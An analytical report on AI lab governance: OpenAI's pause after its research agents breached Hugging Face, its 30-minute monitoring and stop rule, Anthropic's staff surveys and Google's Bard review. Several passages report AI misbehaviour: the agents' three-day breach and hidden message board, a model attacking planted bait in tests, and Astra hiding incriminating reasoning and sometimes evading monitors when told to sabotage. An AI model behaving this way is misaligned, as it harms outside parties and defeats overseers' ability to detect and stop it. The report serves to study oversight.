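At the Black Hat security conference in early August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI then had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on several days of tests and the assessments of experts it did not name. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

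The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on those who wanted to proceed. In June, on-call staff had let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but in August OpenAI restricted Astra before anyone had shown that it was Critical. The announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which was supposed to make such findings. The fate of the Preparedness team is disputed, so it is also unclear who interpreted the results for the group.

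OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The slowdown consisted of several overlapping measures, most of which involved either reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and reward) or inference (running a model).

| Measure | What it covered | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to risky research runs | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, as staff cleared each workload |
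| Shutdown of the research model | All training and use of the main model behind the breach and its derivatives | Complete by 25 July | No general restart announced |
| Astra restrictions | Internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls | 7 August | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning pause | The latest models intended for release | After the incident; exact date unpublished | After two weeks |
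| Hold on the largest run | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Exact date unpublished | 28 August |

Much of the company's work continued despite these measures, including smaller training runs, other research and work on products. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly calls the pause "narrower than the word implies". Some Astra training also continued under the stricter controls, despite the framework's rule about halting development at Critical. OpenAI had not yet made a firm Critical finding, so it could argue that the rule did not yet apply in full.

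The measures were still costly. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Outside experts told *Fortune* that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

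The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the slowdown to reporters and said it was important to build tools to coordinate such pacing across labs and countries. He and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, had both signed a July letter asking the US government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Altman, the chief executive, said that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum". Because the senior researchers and Altman publicly agreed, the events of August are poor evidence of what happens when they disagree.

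OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its September statement that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The two employees' emails suggest that staff may have wanted some of the safeguards before July. If so, the breach made executives more willing to accept the trade-offs.

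### Restart and release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

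The evidence for the safeguards came largely from comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that had taken part in the July breach. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also simulated the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included bait that a cheating model might try to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. However, a model may behave better when it suspects a test, and OpenAI later added to its safety report on Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

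On the day of the announcement, OpenAI declined to say when Astra would come out, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning about Astra, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It is unclear how much of the 27 days was delay, because OpenAI had not missed a published release date. By the end of September, the company had also said that it would not release a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

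The release decision is the least documented step of the summer. In its announcement, OpenAI writes "we believe" without mentioning the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. In its technical report, it says both had a role in reviewing the investigation and the repairs, but such a review is different from clearing Astra for release. The group's recommendation is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether leadership followed it, softened it or overruled it.

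There is also no public record of dissent over the release, but that does not mean everyone agreed. Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn wrote to the group and the committee that, until then, staff had been able to disagree openly inside the company (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

On the kindest reading, OpenAI gave up time and computing power on evidence that was still uncertain, and restarted only after changing its systems. On a harsher reading, it acted after an outside company had suffered the harm OpenAI's own staff had warned about, and it assessed its own work before resuming. Both readings fit the published facts. The most useful evidence for deciding between them would be the group's written recommendation on Astra, with its date.

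### The 30-minute rule

The slowdown also produced a rule that gives working staff some power to stop a model. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

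The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all internal tool use. Up to an hour could pass between a concern and a pause, which is slow for software but short compared with the three days the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems.

The new rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June, provided the system had rated the activity as severe. The alert that day was accurate, and the on-call staff understood roughly what the agents were doing but judged it tolerable. Under the new rule that judgment is not enough, because teams may skip the pause only if the alert is a false alarm.

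OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made this estimate after the event, when it had already improved its monitoring for the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A new form of misconduct might be harder to spot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the released model, found that Astra reveals less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol did. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors.

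The stop authority is therefore narrow. A crane operator can refuse a lift because something feels wrong, whereas OpenAI's teams get their 30-minute power when an automated system pages them. A tester who distrusts a model that has set off no alarm must still persuade somebody. The rule also does not cover the decision to sell a finished model. Three teams share the stop decision, so the research team may call an alert false while the safety team is unsure. The word "conclusively" supports the team that is unsure, but OpenAI has not explained how the teams should settle a disagreement.

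On 26 August OpenAI said it was still working on clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart needs at least as much care as the power to stop a run. On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations because security staff had repaired the server, even though nobody had yet worked out why the agents had attacked it.

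## The case for letting researchers decide

OpenAI's 30-minute rule lets staff stop a model after an automated alarm. Those who favor letting researchers decide would go further, allowing the people who train and test models to halt work on their own judgment and requiring executives to accept the halt.

### The argument

Researchers are likely to notice trouble first, because they read a model's outputs long before anyone summarises them for management. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff may spot flaws before leaders do and know which fixes will backfire. Events at OpenAI over the summer offer some support. Two employees complained about monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, and a team saw the agents' message board more than six weeks before it.

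Much of what researchers know is also tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully write it down. A tester may sense that a model is performing below its ability on a task without a score that proves it. A report to the chief executive then leaves out part of the evidence, so the case looks weaker to the executive than to the tester.

Referring the decision to managers takes time, during which information can be lost. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt their server in July, they erased the message board before the people leading the response understood what it meant. A model in training also keeps changing, so it may have changed by the time executives discuss a tester's concern. On this view, authority should move to researchers as danger rises and return to managers once it has passed.

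On 27 June, the on-call staff were close to the agents yet advised against stopping them, which is a problem for this view. People who see odd behaviour every day may come to treat it as normal. Being close to a problem helps only if the person also knows how to interpret it and expects to be supported if they stop when unsure.

### Lessons from aircraft carriers

The best evidence for moving authority downward comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which carry out dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they reported that even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior.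 Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a mistaken halt and often praised a correct one in public.

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew general principles from such research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). One is deference to expertise, which means that when events speed up, decisions move to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank. Their examples include a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

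Similar rules exist on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker may stop by pulling a cord, and in rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), which cites both examples, also proposes that whoever challenges an AI company's decision should not depend on that decision for pay or promotion. Researchers who hold shares in their lab would find that condition hard to meet.

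Critics object that high-reliability organisations rarely face market competition. Besides the Navy, the Berkeley group studied air traffic control, which the government ran, and an electricity company with a regulated monopoly. None of them would have lost customers to a rival by pausing for a day. An AI lab might lose them, and OpenAI's executives cited the release schedule when they answered the two worried employees. Toyota shows that workers can keep the authority to stop production in a competitive market, but a stopped assembly line usually restarts within minutes, and fixing a fault early saves money.

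Carrier crews also face familiar dangers. They have landed aircraft thousands of times, and everyone agrees that a loose tool is a hazard, whereas a tester who sees a model do something new may have no earlier case to compare it with. The sailor's authority also covers only the next landing, not whether the ship goes to sea. The carrier research therefore supports letting researchers halt a test or training run, at least where someone can review the halt quickly. It offers much less support for letting them decide whether a company may sell a model.

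### Pressure through a public letter

Researchers who lack formal authority can still influence a lab. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation that is going wrong can use "voice", by complaining and trying to change it, or "exit", by leaving. Managers take a complaint more seriously when they fear that the person making it will leave.

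The largest recent use of voice is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that OpenAI's two senior scientists signed. It now has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

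Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. It also does not ask for researchers to have a veto or the authority to stop work inside their own companies. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A lab could support it without changing any release dates. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further than the letter, saying that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

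The letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI extends well beyond safety teams. But we can infer little from it about how the signatories would vote on delaying a particular model from their own employer.

### Leaving

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is an early example of exit. Leike co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. On leaving, he said the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic. Eleven days after his public criticism, OpenAI announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can now block a release. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the criticism had some effect.

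Jacob Coxon, 27, left the industry after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the labs' safety work could not withstand the pressure on it, because researchers who see the hazards carry on for fear that a competitor will move faster. He did not dismiss that work as fake.

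Coxon's argument weakens the case for putting researchers in charge. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, moving the decision from Anthropic's executives to its researchers would change little, since the researchers face the same competition.

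Coxon's resignation set off a flood of messages inside Anthropic, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the surge in public interest in AI risk that followed. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that interest, but it is unclear how much Coxon influenced those calls.

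OpenAI has lost several senior people from safety and ethics. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on OpenAI's mission; and Sandhini Agarwal. Axios does not give their reasons, so we can't assume they all left in protest. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work in August. If Freedman is right, the possibility that researchers will quit can influence a slowdown even when nobody openly threatens to leave.

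The threat works because skilled researchers are scarce. The Brookings commentary quotes one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, and reports pay of $5 million a year or more for the best of them. A lab cannot replace such people quickly, which is partly why OpenAI's staff could force the return of Sam Altman in 2023. But the commentary acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that executives control the budgets, and that others with similar ideas replace those who resign. Researchers who make models more capable also often have more leverage than those who test whether the models are safe.

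### Staying and disagreeing

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". He considered the risk from current models low, so his position was consistent with continuing to release them.

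Hubinger's post shows that a senior Anthropic researcher can criticise the company's readiness openly, but not that such criticism changes decisions. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. A safety researcher who warns about every model may end up in the same position.

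### Which researchers would decide?

Researchers disagree even about what counts as useful safety work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to Anthropic's leaders. Other researchers warn that colleagues who already expect AI to scheme against people may read too much into ambiguous experiments. They compare research on scheming with studies from 50 years ago in which scientists overestimated apes' grasp of language.

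In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made one unnecessary. Both companies employ experienced safety researchers. Both may have been right, since they were dealing with different models and incidents, but an outsider told to "follow the researchers" would not have known which approach to prefer.

The researchers who remain at a lab are also a selected group. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may leave first, and the organisation then loses their objections. Coxon, for example, can no longer object at an Anthropic meeting. Recruitment may have the opposite effect, because safety teams hire from the small community described earlier, whose members already worry about catastrophic risk. A poll of a lab's researchers could therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger, and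 nobody could tell which from the result alone.

Outsiders have trouble correcting for this, since companies control much of what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. A former researcher at the company said that optimistic claims about AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

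Many of these researchers also build the capabilities they would be judging. They understand those capabilities well, but their careers depend on further progress. Still, they do not all favour speed. Coxon worked on pretraining and chief scientists signed the July letter, so job titles are a poor guide to how someone would use the power to stop a model.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

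Anthropic has tried relying on its researchers' judgment. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 capability threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic then had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. The company asked staff how close each of three successive models had come to replacing such a researcher.

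| Model | Respondents | Answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 18, mostly heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool | 2 called it nearly a replacement, with caveats; none thought it had crossed the threshold | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 11 thought replacement unlikely within three months, 3 thought it likely, and 2 thought it already possible | Anthropic contacted the last 5, then reported 0 of 16 |
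| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 | 1 thought it was already a replacement; 4 gave it a 50 percent chance within three months | None |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked staff to spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. It would rule out the threshold if fewer than half the respondents thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its boost to productivity was below threefold. The results met both conditions, and the median respondent estimated that the model doubled productivity.

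By February 2026, the survey mattered much more, because Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic based its decision mainly on what staff thought. It asked them whether there was a more than 50 percent chance that three months of improvements to the model's tools and surrounding software could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher. This time Anthropic set no pass mark in advance.

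Five of the 16 initially said that replacement was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted all five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week's work even with human help. It concluded that they either had been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but Anthropic did not report questioning the 11 whose answers supported release, some of whom might also have changed their answers.

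METR criticised the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so a researcher who put the chance at 1 percent had to tick the same box as one who put it at 45 percent. One part of the form was about abilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see" within three months, which may have nudged people towards a lower estimate. METR also considered 16 responses a small sample. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

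METR also discovered that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, so the accurate result was 15 respondents below 50 percent and one without a direct answer, not 0 of 16. METR still agreed that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

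Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded "Yikes" to the decision in *Claude Opus 4.6*, though he thought it was correct to release the model under its existing safeguards. Anthropic itself called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

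When Mythos Preview produced a similar split, Anthropic said that the numbers would probably fall after a clarifying conversation but did not hold one. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz objected that the answers did not rule out that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. By then, however, version 3 of the policy had raised the threshold to replacing Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

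The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final finding on Mythos Preview, a qualitative judgment based on talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to make the basis for this judgment clear to outsiders. The tacit knowledge people gain from working with a model every day may reveal what tests miss, but nobody outside the company can check it. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 combined examples of the model's failures with internal measures of research speed and outside testing by METR.

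None of these surveys gave researchers power over a release. A respondent who thought a model had crossed the threshold could say so, but the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide otherwise. Under a launch-pad rule, each of the five who gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6 could have held the release until someone resolved their concern. Anthropic spoke to them, but it also decided when their concerns were resolved, and it counted the respondent who never gave a direct answer as a no.

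## The case for policy specialists and written rules

Anthropic's surveys asked researchers about work they do every day. Their skill in training models would have helped them very little if the company had asked whether a chatbot would make lonely people dependent on it, or whether its advice to landlords broke discrimination law. People who want policy specialists to have more say point to questions like these. They also argue that a rule written in advance holds up better under launch pressure than a judgment made at the time.

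### Harms that testers are not trained to judge

A tester can measure how often a model writes sexual content for a user who claims to be 15. A lawyer has to work out whether the company's age check satisfies the law, and a psychologist is better able to judge how such conversations might affect a teenager.

Ordinary model tests can miss some of these harms. Emotional dependence develops over weeks or months, so a user may be harmed even if every answer looks acceptable. Detecting it requires studying the users. OpenAI and a laboratory at MIT did this and published troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025. That month, users were also emailing OpenAI's executives about strange conversations with ChatGPT, according to a report carried by MIT Media Lab.

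OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only catastrophic harm, so it does not address dependence. Labs have no capability thresholds for most everyday harms, and the main protection is the usage policy that their policy staff write.

Policy specialists also know how to make decisions consistent. A lawyer who clears one product and holds back a similar one has to explain the difference in writing, so someone else can check the reasoning. With a written rule and recorded reasons, a reviewer at OpenAI could have challenged the June decision to let the ExploitGym evaluation continue, weeks before colleagues began stopping it.

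### Deciding before the pressure starts

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster took the standard image of precommitment from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He expects his judgment to fail when he hears the song, so he arranges beforehand for the failure to do no damage.

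A release date can distort a lab's judgment in a similar way. Suppose releasing a model on schedule has a benefit to the company of 10 and an expected harm of 15, measured in the same units. Months ahead, the company can see that it should wait. In launch week, the benefit is immediate but the harm is still some way off, and people tend to give less weight to what is not immediate. If executives now count the harm at half its value, or 7.5, they release the model.

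The economist David Laibson used this kind of discounting in 1997 to explain why people save less than they planned to. If B is the benefit, H is the expected harm, and β is the weight that executives give to later harm, a number between 0 and 1, they will go back on their own earlier decision whenever βH < B < H. A written rule prevents this only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than B − βH, which in the example is 2.5. That penalty might be a fine, public embarrassment or the resignation of valued staff.

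A rule can also do harm in this model. If new evidence reduces the expected harm from 15 to 6, the company ought to release, but a rigid threshold would still stop it. Outsiders can't easily tell an executive who has learned something from one who has given in to pressure, since both will say that the old rule no longer fits the facts.

A threshold set in advance also shifts the burden of proof. A worried employee only has to show that the result crossed the threshold, and anyone who wants to proceed must argue for an exception.

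### What a threshold leaves open

Rules still need interpreting. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. It plainly bans cars, but somebody has to decide whether it also bans roller skates. A lab's staff face the same problem when they must decide whether a product is a "release" or only a trial.

Measurement leaves even more room for interpretation. A rule might require a lab to hold back any model that lets at least half of untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Staff must then choose who counts as untrained, how long the volunteers get, and whether to leave the model's filters on. If 9 of 20 volunteers succeed, the measured rate is 45 percent, which is below the threshold, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percent. The model passes if the rule refers to the measured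 rate, but fails if the lab must show that the true rate is below half. A policy specialist who settles that wording in advance may have more influence on the release than the tester who runs the experiment.

### OpenAI's adult mode

A dispute over erotica in ChatGPT gave specialists in psychological harm a chance to influence a launch. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI described the council's role as advising the company and asking it questions, and said, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

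Hours later, Sam Altman announced on X that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. His own staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. After heavy criticism, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. He compared the plan to the age limits on R-rated films, and said OpenAI would still refuse content that harmed other people and would respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis. Altman has a point, since knowing the risks doesn't entitle a psychologist to choose what competent adults read. He also suggested, according to the *Journal*, that erotica would help growth and revenue.

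OpenAI had already told the council's members that it planned to go ahead when it briefed them in January 2026. All eight objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and thought that minors would get access to it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", thinking of users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT.

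The age check gave the second worry some support. At one point OpenAI's software was classifying about 12 percent of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have opened the feature to around 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Both statements may be true, but comparing the software with other software doesn't answer the advisers' question of whether the remaining errors were tolerable for this product.

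Some employees shared the council's doubts. According to The Decoder, they worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material, and the loss of real relationships. Engineers were also struggling to block scenes of abuse reliably while permitting other erotica.

Ryan Beiermeister was the OpenAI vice president whose product policy team wrote rules and safeguards for how people could use the company's products. Before OpenAI dismissed her in January, she had told colleagues that she opposed the plan. TechSpot reported that, according to the *Journal*'s sources, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". Futurism reported that OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that it had not dismissed her over any concern she had raised. No public evidence shows that her objections contributed to her dismissal.

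OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, saying it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, and on 26 March it put the plan on hold indefinitely. The news agency AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it first wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment. The *Financial Times* also reported that investors saw a risk to the company's reputation and little money to be made. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* says that models that had previously avoided such material were difficult to retrain. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) said there was still no launch date.

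The advisers got the outcome they wanted, and OpenAI's stated reason resembles one of theirs, but it is much less clear that they caused the outcome. Their unanimous objection in January did not stop the work. The decision in March came after investors had complained and while OpenAI was dropping other side projects, including its video app Sora. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were together decisive. OpenAI may have used the advisers' argument for a decision it made under pressure from investors.

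The council seems to have had more influence over how OpenAI built products than over whether to build them. Members helped decide which parental controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits the council with help on another feature, which lets adults name a trusted contact, but the company had already decided to make all these products.

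### Google's review of Bard

Google had an internal review process when it prepared its chatbot Bard for release in early 2023, and a manager changed what the reviewers had written. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" that December. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

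Google scored its products on several measures of readiness. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that a product still had to score 100 percent on child safety. On "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she said 80 or 85 percent might be enough, and that the company might not have time to reach 99. She said openly that the aim was to speed up releases. Google kept the measure and the review, but a product that would previously have failed could now pass.

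Employees who tried Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would have caused a crash and its advice on scuba diving could have killed someone. In February, one wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a note that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready.

People familiar with the matter told *The New York Times* that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to a reprint in Communications Today. Gennai said reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and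 business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it chose a limited experiment because of these debates. It opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Abbott's distinction between diagnosis and treatment helps separate the two complaints against Gennai. If reviewers were only meant to describe risks, deleting their recommendation limited them to diagnosis and left treatment to executives. Google could defend that as a division of labour. Playing down the severity of the risks would be more serious, because it would change the diagnosis, and leaders who read only the revised version would not have known how worried the reviewers were. Comparing the two versions of the document would show whether she did this, but Google has not published them.

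Bloomberg's report does not describe anyone harmed by the released chatbot, so the launch may have been a reasonable risk. The episode is better evidence that the ethics review had little binding power. Two employees said that most products did not need a review at all, and calling this one an "experiment" was enough to limit what its reviewers could recommend.

### How ethics and risk staff gain or lose influence

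Sociologists had already described the position that Google's reviewers were in. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". These employees had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that the cleverest people, usually engineers, could sort out ethical problems themselves; that any such problem had a technical fix, such as a checklist or a tool; and that a company should not lose its market over ethics. Ethics owners who accepted these beliefs could get things done, but mostly things that did not threaten the product.

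In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found three obstacles: companies organised work around launches, rewarded measurable results, and reorganised teams so often that ethics workers kept losing the contacts they relied on. Without firm procedures to support them, people who raised problems did so at their own risk, which was greatest for those from marginalised groups.

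Google employees told Bloomberg much the same. One said that managers discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected a performance review. Nyalleng Moorosi, a former researcher at the company, said that in ethical AI "you were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready". Doing that job properly slows launches that colleagues need to get promoted. Interviews like these can't show how common the problem is, since people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but the academic study and the journalists reached the same account independently.

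Specialists need more than formal authority to get their instructions followed. Ruthanne Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) compared two groups of safety specialists in university laboratories. Both had the right to tell scientists what to do, but scientists often ignore such instructions. One group handed its menial work to others, while the second kept doing it. That work regularly brought the second group into the laboratories, so its members knew how the scientists worked and could fix small problems before they became confrontations. Scientists followed the second group's instructions more readily.

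*How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), by Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo, reports a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks. The managers gained influence when they built tools, such as reports and ways of planning for bad outcomes, that people elsewhere in the bank understood and used in their own decisions. They had less influence when their expertise stayed inside technical models that only the risk staff could operate. Two banks are a small sample, and the study measured the managers' influence, not whether they were right.

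A policy specialist in an AI lab could both review user complaints and turn the worst cases into tests. Reading complaints is dull, but a specialist who does it every week will find problems that the product team has missed. If engineers then run the tests on every new version, a judgment about harm becomes part of their routine. OpenAI's wellbeing council is badly placed to do this because it is outside the company and meets with it only at intervals.

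This kind of influence takes months to build, and a reorganisation can destroy it in a day. It may also depend on rarely saying no. A risk manager whom everyone finds helpful has good reason not to raise an objection that would make them unwelcome.

### Can a policy specialist challenge a test result?

A policy specialist who reads that a model refused 99 percent of harmful requests needs to know whether the testers tried hard to trick it. Someone without technical training may not think to ask, or may accept a poor answer. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said that many of the company's reviewers had no background in AI and did not understand how the products worked. The employee also said that department heads could change who carried out a review, and that product teams could refuse a request for tests. Google responded that these were old claims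 from a single former employee and did not accurately describe how it launches products, so they deserve caution. The risk exists even if the claims about Google are wrong, because an executive who wants an easy review can look for a reviewer who won't ask difficult questions.

Evidence about people is also easy for engineers to dismiss. The study of heavy ChatGPT users led OpenAI's safety researchers to consider prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The company set the idea aside for months, until reports appeared that some users had been badly affected. The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needed much less proof than a decision to withhold a model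 would.

Labs could reduce both problems with a version of Abbott's divided settlement, in which the tester certifies the measurements and the policy specialist certifies that they answer the question in the rule.

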